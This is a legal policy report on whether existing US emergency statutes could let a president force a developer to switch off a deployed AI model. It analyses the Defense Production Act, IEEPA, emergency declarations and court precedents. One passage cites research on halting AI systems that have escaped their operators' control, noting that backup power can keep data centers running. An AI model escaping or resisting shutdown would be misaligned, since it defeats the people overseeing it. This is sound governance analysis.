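# Could a US President Use Existing Emergency Powers to Halt an AI Model?

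## What a halt order is and where the power to give one could come from

US presidents have wide powers over private companies in wartime and emergencies, nearly all of them granted by statute. None of these statutes mentions switching off an AI model. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

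Without such a law, a president would have to rely on an older one, and there are four main candidates. The Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 lets the president direct private industry to serve the national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions with a foreign element during a declared emergency. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, also cited as § 606 (its number in the US Code), grants war and emergency powers over communications equipment. Export-control law (the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations under it) lets the Commerce Department require a license before sensitive goods, software or know-how reach foreigners. It was the legal basis for the June 2026 order that led the developer Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide.

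A halt order is a binding government order that requires a developer to stop offering, running or training a named AI model. The definition covers several acts, which differ in who must carry them out and how much they achieve.

### Four kinds of halt

A government can step in as early as the training run, the long computation that produces a model. Stopping the run prevents a future model but does not affect existing ones. After training, a government can block the release, so the developer still has the model but customers cannot get it. The Trump administration may already have something close to this power in practice. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's AI framework, which was still unpublished in mid-October, as a "de facto" licensing system.

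To halt a model that has already been released, the government has to order its withdrawal. The leading US models mostly run on servers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests to them through an app or an API (an interface for other software). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the model weights never leave those servers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. To withdraw such a model, the developer only has to stop answering requests. Closing a data center is cruder because it also takes down whatever else the building hosts and misses copies of the model in other buildings.

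*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks the possible responses, ending with the least precise and most disruptive. A model-level shutdown needs only the developer. A facility-level shutdown needs the data center's operator, who may be unwilling or out of reach. The last option, cutting the electricity, needs a utility or grid operator, and in two recent events on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. The paper concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly. It deals with AI systems that have escaped their operators' control, which is a harder problem than a company that refuses to comply, but its practical lesson that a fast halt has to go through the developer seems to apply to both.

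All of this changes when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then download and keep a copy.

| Kind of halt | If the developer alone holds the weights | If the weights are already public |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a training run | Prevents the new model | Prevents the developer's next model; others can go on modifying the published one |
| Blocking a release | Keeps the model from customers | Too late for this model |
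| Withdrawing a deployed model | Ends access for everyone | Ends the developer's own service; other copies keep running |
| Closing a data center | Removes the model from that site | Removes it from that site, with many others available |

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about leaked or stolen weights, which could leave the government much less able to respond. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can use and alter open models with little oversight, so authorities may not know what there is to stop. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, as Colgan and colleagues note, so the sites that could host a public model are smaller, more numerous and harder to detect. A halt order could still bind the developer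 and the large US cloud companies, which would make a public model less convenient to use, but it could not recall existing copies.

### The test order

This report compares the four laws by asking whether each could authorize the same order. The president orders a US developer to switch off one deployed model for all users within a day, against the developer's will. In this scenario, only the developer holds the weights, so obeying the order is at least technically possible.

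"All users" includes Americans at home, so laws that reach only exports or foreign transactions would be hard to apply. A one-day deadline leaves no time for a new regulation with public comment, or for most lawsuits. And because the developer objects, the government cannot rely on the informal requests and voluntary agreements it often uses with technology companies.

### Why the president needs a statute

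A president cannot issue the test order on the authority of the office alone. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, the steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before it was due to begin, President Truman ordered the secretary of commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the national defense. Two statutes allowed seizures of property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. One was the DPA, whose seizure procedure (since lapsed) the government called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. The government instead claimed an inherent power based on the president's constitutional roles as chief executive and commander in chief.

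Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, held that the power had to come either from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected emergency seizure as a way to deal with strikes. The president's command of the armed forces did not allow him to take over private property at home to keep production going.

Lawyers now turn more often to Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which sorted presidential acts by their relation to the will of Congress. The president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication. Where Congress has neither granted nor denied a power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight", and the outcome is likely to depend more on events than on legal theory. The president's power is at its "lowest ebb" when the act goes against the will of Congress, and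 a court can then uphold the act only by finding that the Constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control. Jackson placed the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had set its own procedures for seizing property and Truman had used none of them.

A halt order with no statute behind it would fall, at best, in Jackson's "zone of twilight". The president's lawyers could argue that Congress has never dealt with AI shutdowns, and Jackson wrote that congressional "inertia, indifference or quiescence" may sometimes invite a president to act. Opponents would reply that Congress has set general conditions for blocking transactions, directing production and closing communications facilities, and that a president who skips those conditions is repeating Truman's mistake. The introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act is weak evidence for either side, since the Court in the steel case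 pointed to a proposal that Congress had rejected, not one that had merely been introduced. The opponents probably have the stronger argument, and any competent government lawyer would want to cite a statute.

### The statutes on offer

In July 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organization, published *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the first broad survey of what that statute might be. The memo's subject, "AI Oversight", is broader than a halt order. The term means a full regime under which the government would track and license advanced AI hardware and the creation and spread of frontier models (the most capable ones). The institute's short answer to whether existing law could support such a regime is "no".

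The long answer covers eleven groups of authorities in descending order of likely relevance. The first three are the DPA, export controls and the emergency powers, among which the institute rates IEEPA well above Section 706. The other eight are conditions on federal funding, the consumer-protection powers of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), review of foreign investment, the Atomic Energy Act, copyright, antitrust, the laws against biological and chemical weapons, and the federal program that controls dangerous pathogens. The institute deliberately included a wide range of authorities. It estimated how likely the government was to use each one, but not how each would fare in court, because it thought that would depend too much on the details.

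Most of the powers on the list could not support the test order. The FTC has come closest to forcing models out of existence, through settlements that required companies to delete models they had developed with illegally collected data, but it has to work one enforcement case at a time. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the attorney general can seek an injunction against acts that would disclose nuclear weapons data, but a judge has to grant it. Funding conditions bind only companies that take the money. The four laws that might work within a day are all in the top three groups. The institute's "no" does not settle whether they would, because a permanent licensing system for an industry needs much more statutory authority than one order against one model. The institute was also writing two years before the government first used export controls to cut off access to a model.

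### Declaring an emergency

Outside a declared war, the president must declare a national emergency before using IEEPA or Section 706. The DPA and export-control law have no such requirement. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring an emergency. Congress passed it after a Senate committee, which was set up to study the only emergency it knew was in force, found three others.

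Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act (NEA) is simple. The president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress at once and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal (NEA, reprinted in U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives*). The president must also specify which statutory powers the government will use (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court*, 2026). The NEA does not define "national emergency", and nobody has to approve the declaration, so the process could take an afternoon.

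Emergencies are much harder to end than to start. Each one lapses on its anniversary unless the president gives notice in the preceding 90 days that it will continue, which presidents routinely do. The emergency that President Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in force in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*. Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. The act gives a committee 15 days to report such a resolution and the full chamber three more days to vote. The other chamber then gets the same amount of time, so even this fast-track process can take more than a month. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) counted 16 such resolutions since 1976, one of which became law. Under the act, each house "shall meet to consider a vote"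 on ending an emergency every six months, but Congress has treated this as optional and mostly not done it.

Critics argue that presidents have begun to exploit this arrangement. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, counts only five declarations before 2019 that did not involve IEEPA, all after sudden events such as the September 11 attacks, and dates the change to President Trump's use of an emergency to fund a border wall. Somin (2026), in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, calls on Congress to limit these powers. Diamond (2026) opens his case for reform, *One Emergency After Another*, with Jackson's warning in the steel case that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". For the test order, the declaration is close to a formality. Any obstacle will come from the wording of the particular statute or from the limits that courts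 apply to all emergency statutes.

### Limits on any halt order

The major questions doctrine is the courts' rule that a power of vast economic or political importance needs clear authorization from Congress. Judges consider how much the claimed power would affect and whether earlier presidents ever claimed it under the same statute. If the power is both sweeping and new, general wording in the statute will not support it. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court's tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, but only two other justices joined that part of his opinion.

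Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that under the doctrine the government would need new legislation to require approval of models before release. It is less clear that the doctrine would apply to the test order, because an order against one model leaves the rest of the industry alone and looks more like ordinary enforcement than a new national policy. But a statute that lets the president switch off one model for everyone presumably lets the president switch off any model, and courts consider the breadth of the power claimed as well as how the president has used it so far.

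The First Amendment raises a different problem, because courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, orders that stop speech before it happens. In the 1990s courts struck down export rules against publishing encryption software on this ground. Mark and Scher think the amendment likely protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with a model, but not the weights. The Institute for Law & AI also sees a stronger case for restricting weights, which direct a computer and mean nothing to a human reader. Mark and Scher would treat limits on release or API access as an "administrative" prior restraint, which courts can accept if the procedure has enough safeguards. A "classic" prior restraint is presumed unconstitutional, and the government can justify it only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. But their analysis assumes an orderly approval process. The test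 order has no process, and it takes a writing tool away from people who are already using it, so a challenge to it would be stronger than one to a licensing scheme.

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process generally requires the federal government to give notice and a chance to be heard before it takes away property or liberty. Mark and Scher consider the due process risk to a licensing scheme negligible if regulators make clear what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A developer whose model is already on the market has a stronger claim than a license applicant because it has customers and contracts to lose. But courts have long let the government act first in a genuine emergency and hear the owner afterwards. A due process claim would therefore be more likely to get the developer a prompt hearing than to block the order on its first day.

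### Obeying first and suing afterwards

A company that thinks an order is unlawful can refuse and wait for the government to act, or comply and sue. The steel companies obeyed "under protest" and went to court. A district judge ruled for them on April 30, three weeks after the seizure, and an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day. The Supreme Court heard the case on May 12 and decided it on June 2. Although that is very fast for a constitutional case, the companies still spent almost eight weeks under an unlawful order.

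An AI developer would have other reasons to comply. Willful violations of IEEPA or export-control law can carry up to 20 years in prison, and few executives would take that risk based on a legal opinion. Complying also would not necessarily weaken a lawsuit against the order. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies could claim compensation later, but the Supreme Court disagreed because much of the damage would be difficult or impossible to measure. A developer that was losing customers every hour could likewise argue that it needed a quick injunction because its losses would be hard to measure. Anthropic pulled both models within hours of receiving the June 2026 order, according to Rozenshtein.

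The government depends on the developer's obedience because it cannot shut a model down itself. If a developer refused, the government would realistically have to go to court, as Colgan and colleagues argue, and by then the one-day deadline would have passed. But a company will probably obey any order that has a plausible statute behind it, even one its lawyers expect to defeat. A president could therefore keep a model offline for days or weeks on authority that a court later rejects.

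## The Defense Production Act: from reporting rules to threats of compulsion

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their models, and the Trump administration threatened to use it to make Anthropic supply a model. Neither tried to use it to stop a model. Whether the act could support the test order depends mainly on a few broad words in Title I that presidents have rarely relied on.

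### What is left of the act

Congress passed the act in 1950, soon after North Korea invaded South Korea. It let four of the act's original seven titles lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Titles I, III and VII remain. Title II, one of the four that lapsed, allowed the government to requisition property and contained the seizure procedure that Truman found too slow in the steel case. The act therefore no longer gives the president an express power to seize a developer's servers.

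Title I holds the powers of compulsion, most of them in 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a). Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, distinguishes the routine power in that provision from the much broader ones. Under the routine power, a contract that the president considers "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" must "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". Agencies use this power regularly, including for software. Under the broader powers, the president can "require acceptance and performance" of such contracts by any company able to do the work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions, and to such extent" as national defense seems to require.

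The Commerce Department prioritizes contracts through "rated orders", which carry either a DO or a DX rating. Rated orders take precedence over unrated ones, and DX orders take precedence over DO orders.

The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that the president must also find that a material is "scarce and critical" and essential to national defense, and that the government could not otherwise meet its needs without serious hardship in the civilian market. The statute requires these findings for controls on the general distribution of a material, so they matter more for allocation than for a single priority contract.

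Under Title III, the government can offer companies loans, loan guarantees, purchases and subsidies to expand production that national defense needs. In October 2026, for example, the administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). A developer can turn down a subsidy, so Title III is no use for the test order.

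Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers. Section 705 lets the president collect information from companies. Section 708 protects companies from antitrust suits when they make voluntary agreements that the president has approved. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that such an agreement could pause large training runs or set a pace for them. This is probably the least contentious way to slow AI development under the act, but it requires the developers' consent, and in the test order the developer objects.

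Congress has repeatedly widened the act's definition of "national defense", and official guidance on Title I now covers terrorism, cyberattacks, pandemics and catastrophic disasters. In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that this expansion has turned a wartime law into a general-purpose tool of economic intervention. The broad definition would help a president who wanted to halt a model, because a model that can break into computer networks is easy to describe as a national defense problem. But finding a power in the act that lets the president switch the model off is harder.

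### Executive Order 14110

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, a wide-ranging order on AI. Section 4.2 told the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could also serve dangerous ends. The companies had to describe their training runs and the security around them. They also had to report who held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The department began requiring reports no later than January 29, 2024. (A separate part of the order relied on IEEPA to gather information on foreign customers of US cloud companies.)

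The order did not specify which part of the DPA it relied on. The Institute for Law & AI concluded from its wording, and from later Commerce Department statements, that the main basis was § 705, which allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". That power suited a reporting rule, but it does not allow the president to forbid anything. Under Section 4.2 of the order, a developer that filed its reports could still release the model, however alarming the test results were.

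Even so, Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some technology lobby groups questioned whether the order was legal. Critics argued that the act is about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. A paper from the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University, traced the order to worries about broad "societal harms" such as discrimination and job losses, and noted that the order relied on a Cold War defense law.

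The Institute for Law & AI called the two objections "legally dubious". That seems right for a reporting rule. Section 705 is about gathering information, so it hardly matters whether the purpose is to increase production, and the act does not require a declared emergency. The institute's own concern was that Executive Order 14110 required reports indefinitely and in peacetime. The Commerce Department had mostly used § 705 for one-off surveys of defense-related industries, and the last one to cover AI was in 1994. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush warned that even peacetime surveys under § 705 would "intrude inappropriately" on American businesses.

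The courts never settled the argument, because President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) reports that he also told officials to end all of Biden's measures to regulate advanced models. Rozenshtein thinks the rescinded order is still a precedent that makes it harder for a developer to argue that the DPA does not apply to AI at all, though it does little to show that any particular demand under Title I is lawful.

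### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

The first serious threat to use Title I against an AI developer came on February 24, 2026. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the DPA unless the company accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that ruled out using Anthropic's model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, but in January Hegseth directed that all of the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

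Rozenshtein's analysis, published the next day, depends on what the government wanted. It might have wanted the same Claude without the contractual restrictions, or for Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safeguards. The difference matters because it is unclear whether the act can force a company to supply something it does not already make.

On that question, Rozenshtein relies on James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces who now teaches law at Syracuse University. Baker reports that some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), believe they can force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. But he does not find that power in the text, and he argues that Congress should have stated it clearly if it meant to grant it. The Commerce Department's regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c),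 partly supports him. Unless the department directs otherwise, a company may reject a rated order if it is for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed", or if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale.

If the government demanded Claude without the contractual restrictions, it could argue that the model is the same and only the terms differ. The allocation power expressly covers "conditions", and Rozenshtein thinks its breadth arguably favors the government here. A demand to retrain the model looks much more like a demand for a new product. The government could point to the act's definition of "services", which includes developing critical technology, but Rozenshtein doubts that courts would accept this. Forced retraining would also raise an unsettled First Amendment question, because it might compel a company to express values it rejects.

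Baker is wary of the allocation power in general. The government has barely used it since the Korean War, and he describes its language as the kind that executive branch lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". He also notes that a power can be useful without being invoked, since the possibility of its use may persuade a company to negotiate. That did not happen in this case, and on the day of the deadline Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools, according to Business Today's *Trump vs Anthropic* (2026).

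So the episode left Title I untested against an AI developer. It is also a poor precedent for a halt order, because Hegseth wanted Anthropic to supply more than it was willing to, while a halt order would require a developer to supply nothing.

### Could Title I switch a model off?

The objection that the act is about production, not restriction, was weak against a reporting rule but is much stronger against a halt order, although the act's history does not entirely support it. When President Truman signed the act, he explained that it would also let the government "cut down the production of non-essential civilian goods that use up critical materials", as Schadlow recalls in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a paper for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. During the Korean War, the government rationed aluminum and copper between military and civilian factories. A civilian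 manufacturer that lost its copper might well have had to stop a production line.

But those restrictions kept copper from one factory so that another could use it, a purpose that a halt order lacks. The later record is similar, although experts disagree about what it includes. The Institute for Law & AI finds no use of the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, whereas Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits. Either way, the supplies still went to somebody. The institute writes that the government used its priority power during the pandemic to stimulate production, "rather than to prevent or regulate" it.

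A president's lawyers would probably try to disguise the test order as one of the act's familiar tools. The simplest way would be for the Pentagon to place DX-rated orders for so much of the developer's computing power that none remained for ordinary customers. This would be expensive, and a court might ask what the Pentagon was doing with it all. It also might not work, because a rated order displaces commercial business in general, so the developer could drop its older models and keep the one the president wanted gone. If the order was for bare computing power and the developer sells only access to models, § 700.13(c) would by default allow it to refuse. A cloud company would have a harder time refusing because it does rent out servers, but the developer could look for capacity elsewhere. Rated orders might make the model slow or scarce, but they are unlikely to take it away from every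 user within a day.

Allocation could be more direct. The Institute for Law & AI describes a scheme in which the government would allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that met its licensing requirements, or order the others to put different work ahead of dangerous models. It considers this possible in theory but "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. The scheme is aimed at future hardware and models, whereas a deployed model already has its chips, so the government would have to reallocate servers that are in use. If it took a share of them, the developer could again choose what to cut. If it instead barred one named model from running on the developer's servers, it would be banning a use of computing power, which would be hard to describe as an allocation.

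The version that best fits the text would allocate the model itself. Access to a model is plausibly a "service", and the president might reserve all of it for the government. The public would lose access, but the model would keep running, so this would not quite satisfy the test order. The government could argue that "to such extent" has no upper limit. It would then have to explain why national defense required the whole output of a model it considered too dangerous for anyone else to use. Rozenshtein noticed a similar contradiction in February, when Hegseth called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" while threatening to compel it to supply the military.

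The scarcity requirement would be a further problem if it applied, because a model, unlike copper, does not run out when people use it. Computing power is scarce, so an order to conserve it might meet the requirement, but an order to prevent cyberattacks would have nothing to do with scarcity.

The major questions doctrine also weighs against the government, although a court could not object that Congress never meant to authorize compulsion, since the act is openly about directing the economy. Rozenshtein argues that a demand becomes harder to defend the further it moves from priority access to existing products, and the test order is about as far from that as a demand can get. Nobody appears to have used Title I to take a lawful product away from every customer because the product itself was dangerous. If a president tried this with an AI model, the order would probably fail in court.

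The act carries criminal penalties for disobedience, so the developer would probably obey in the meantime, as the steel companies did. Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, expected Anthropic to obey a formal order and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can sometimes grant within days.

### Compulsory vetting as a smaller test

In May 2026, the Trump administration was considering a review system that would give the government first access to powerful new models. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, argued that the DPA could not support even this measure, which is milder than a halt order. They wrote that the president would be "hard pressed to find a clear hook" for compulsory vetting of a model with little direct connection to a specific defense effort or to the country's industrial base. They were not persuaded by Section 705 either,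 because they regard Title VII as a "potpourri" of provisions that help officials administer the rest of the act, and read its information power as a way to find weak points in supply chains. They recommended that developers voluntarily submit models for government testing two or three weeks before release.

Ball and Frazier's argument applies only partly to a halt, though it would seem odd if the act could make a developer withdraw a model but not show it to the government. They describe Title I as a power to make companies prioritize and accept contracts, and they do not discuss allocation, which is the government's best argument for a halt. They were also considering a standing program for the whole industry, while an order against one model during a crisis would be more closely tied to a specific threat. Their argument is strongest against a precautionary halt, where officials suspect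 a model is dangerous but cannot point to an attack or a defense program that it affects.

In September 2026, Trump dismissed calls for new AI rules and said all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*. He maintained that the government could already deal with AI threats through the DPA and other national security laws, Phillips (2026) reports in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*. Experts cautioned in the same article that nobody had tested these laws against frontier models. Trump's statement is better evidence of what he might try than of what a court would allow. When his administration wanted to restrict two models in June, it used export-control law rather than the DPA.

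### An act that expires on December 11

Most of the DPA expires unless Congress renews it. Congress has done so at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but it let the act lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. Since then it has extended the act for only months at a time, first to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30.

The act is still in force as of December 5, 2026, but it is close to expiring. On September 2, Trump signed a stopgap funding law that also extended a broad range of programs (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft text, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the DPA's expiry from September 30 to December 11. In *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, the American Subcontractors Association, a trade group,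 also lists the DPA among the laws the bill extended.

Another short extension seems likely. Lawmakers expect a new stopgap funding bill lasting until February or March, according to *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026). On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a procedural step toward combining the stopgap with the annual defense bill, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). The last three DPA extensions were all part of stopgap or annual defense bills. But the package had no final text as of December 3, and a dispute over military operations against Iran could still delay it.

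If Congress misses the deadline, the president loses the powers in Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections that do not expire, including section 708 on voluntary agreements but not § 4511. During a lapse, a president who wanted to halt a model could still use the act to approve an industry agreement, but not to compel anyone.

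A longer renewal might come with tighter limits. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would extend the law to September 2031 and restrict the priority power to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. That restriction would do little to prevent a halt order, because emergencies are easy to declare. A proposal for the annual defense bill, submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, would limit controls on the civilian market to one year, with a possible extension of up to 180 days. An order meant to halt a model within a day could still take effect well within that limit.

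## IEEPA and Section 706: the two powers that need a declared emergency

IEEPA and Section 706 look more promising than the DPA as a basis for a halt order, since IEEPA includes a power to "prohibit" and Section 706 a power to close facilities. But after declaring an emergency, the president would still have difficulty fitting the order to either statute, because Congress wrote IEEPA for foreign dealings and Section 706 for radio and telephone networks. Ball and Frazier dismissed both statutes along with the DPA.

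### What IEEPA allows

IEEPA requires both the emergency and the order to have a foreign connection. The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source is "in whole or substantial part outside the United States" (U.S. Code, *International Emergency Economic Powers*). The order must deal with certain cross-border payments or with property "in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest" (U.S. Code, *Title 50—War and National Defense § 1702*). Within those limits, the president may "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" almost any use of such property by anyone under US jurisdiction, including American companies.

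Some lesser-known provisions would help a president act quickly. Since 2001, the president has been able to block property during an investigation. If the evidence is classified, the government can show it to the judge without showing it to the company. A company that obeys in good faith is immune from lawsuits over what it did, so customers could not hold a developer liable for withdrawing a model. Disobeying risks a civil penalty of the greater of $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, in addition to the criminal penalties.

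But the president may not use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", personal communications that involve no transfer of value, or the import and export of "information or informational materials". Congress passed the second exception, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988, after the government had seized shipments of books and magazines from embargoed countries. In 1994, Congress extended it to information "regardless of format or medium of transmission". The amendment does not protect some export-controlled items. However, the text defines those items partly by reference to two sections of an export law that Congress repealed in 2018, so it is unclear how this limit applies to today's export controls.

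The Institute for Law & AI thinks it is also unclear whether sending model weights abroad would count as exporting information.

### IEEPA and AI so far

President Biden applied IEEPA to AI twice in 2023. In August, he declared an emergency over sensitive technologies, including AI, in "countries of concern" and told the Treasury to prohibit some American investment there. In October, he issued Executive Order 14110, whose provisions on cloud companies relied on an emergency that President Obama had declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad.

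To carry them out, the Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024. US cloud providers would have to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would also have to report any transaction with a foreign customer that could result in training a powerful model usable for cyberattacks. According to the Institute for Law & AI, this use of IEEPA was much less controversial than the order's use of the DPA. That is not surprising, because both of IEEPA's conditions were easy to meet when the customers were foreign and the attacks would come from abroad.

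Neither measure restricted what a US developer could offer to Americans. The institute suggests that a president could go further by requiring US developers to pass safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, or by requiring foreign companies to meet safety standards before selling in the United States. Those requirements would still not affect American customers of US developers.

In 2024, two progressive policy groups, the Center for American Progress and Governing for Impact, proposed a more ambitious use of IEEPA. Their chapter on presidential powers, *The White House*, suggested that IEEPA might reach a dangerous model developed and used entirely within the United States if the model was trained or run on foreign-made chips. The threat would then arguably have its source "in substantial part" abroad. The chapter also recommended that the National Security Council prepare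 a memorandum on AI emergencies, including the criteria that would trigger government action and the legal powers available.

The groups presented this as something for the government to explore, and it seems unlikely to work. A model does not become a foreign threat because a factory in Taiwan made its chips. Even if it did, the government would still have to find a foreign interest in the property, and a manufacturer normally has no interest in a chip after selling it. If courts accepted the argument anyway, IEEPA would cover nearly every computer in the country, and its foreign conditions would exclude very little.

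### The TikTok injunctions

The closest precedent for using IEEPA to switch off a popular online service is President Trump's attempt to ban the video app TikTok in 2020. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was Chinese, so IEEPA's foreign conditions were not an obstacle. In his August 6 order, Trump warned that China might use the app to obtain Americans' personal data and spread propaganda. The Commerce Department then prohibited five kinds of transactions. App stores were to stop distributing TikTok on September 27, and on November 12 other companies were to stop hosting it, delivering its content, carrying its traffic and using its code. The department did not forbid Americans to use TikTok, but the app could not work without these services.

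TikTok sued on September 18. Nine days later, in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, Judge Nichols (2020) blocked the app-store ban a few hours before it was due to take effect. On October 30, in a case brought by three people who made a living from TikTok videos, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked all five prohibitions, and Nichols did the same in December. Beetlestone's opinion is attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Notice of Appeal* (2020).

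The government argued that it was regulating only business-to-business transactions, not information. Both judges thought this argument probably failed because IEEPA's exceptions also bar regulating information "indirectly". The government also warned that the judges' reading of the exceptions would create an "IEEPA-free zone" for foreign-controlled technology, but *An “IEEPA-Free Zone” for TikTok and other Chinese Mobile Applications?* (Jeydel and Egan, 2021) notes that Beetlestone was not convinced. These preliminary rulings by two trial judges about who was likely to win do not bind other courts, but they are the best guide to how a court might treat an AI service.

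The judges disagreed about what makes a regulation "indirect", and the difference could decide an AI case. Beetlestone looked at the effect, which was that more than 100 million Americans would no longer be able to share material with each other and with users abroad. Nichols, in the second opinion in *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020) from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, looked at the government's aims, as stated in its decision documents. He suggested that the government might be able to shut down the *New York Times* for smuggling drugs with its newspapers, but could not shut it down to stop the news, even by forbidding banks and paper suppliers to deal with it.

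A halt order based on fear of what people might learn from a model, such as how to make a pathogen, would therefore be legally vulnerable under either approach, because it would target information. An order against a model that foreign hackers were using to break into computer networks would have a better chance under Nichols's approach, because it would target the attacks. It might still fail under Beetlestone's, because foreign users would lose all the text and images they get from the model for harmless purposes.

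The government would have some arguments that it lacked in the TikTok cases. Many users pay for AI models, so their conversations arguably involve a "transfer of anything of value". Nichols held that the payment has to be between the participants in the communication, but with a chatbot the developer is arguably one of them. Also, unlike a TikTok video, a model's answer doesn't exist until a user asks for it. A Treasury regulation denies the protection for informational materials to anything "not fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. Nichols gave this regulation little weight because he thought it went further than the statute allowed, but another judge might give it more.

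TikTok also won on procedure. Nichols found that the Commerce Department had probably acted arbitrarily because it never considered waiting to see whether ByteDance would sell the app. An agency that drafted a halt order in a day could easily make a similar mistake. The president could avoid this problem by issuing the order personally, since the Administrative Procedure Act, the basis of TikTok's claim, does not cover presidents. Even then, as Beetlestone noted, courts could decide whether the order went beyond what IEEPA allows.

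### What the tariff ruling changed

On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize the president to impose tariffs. The six justices in the majority agreed that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, and that none of the statute's other verbs grants that power either. Only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined the part of Chief Justice Roberts's opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine, because the other three justices in the majority thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough.

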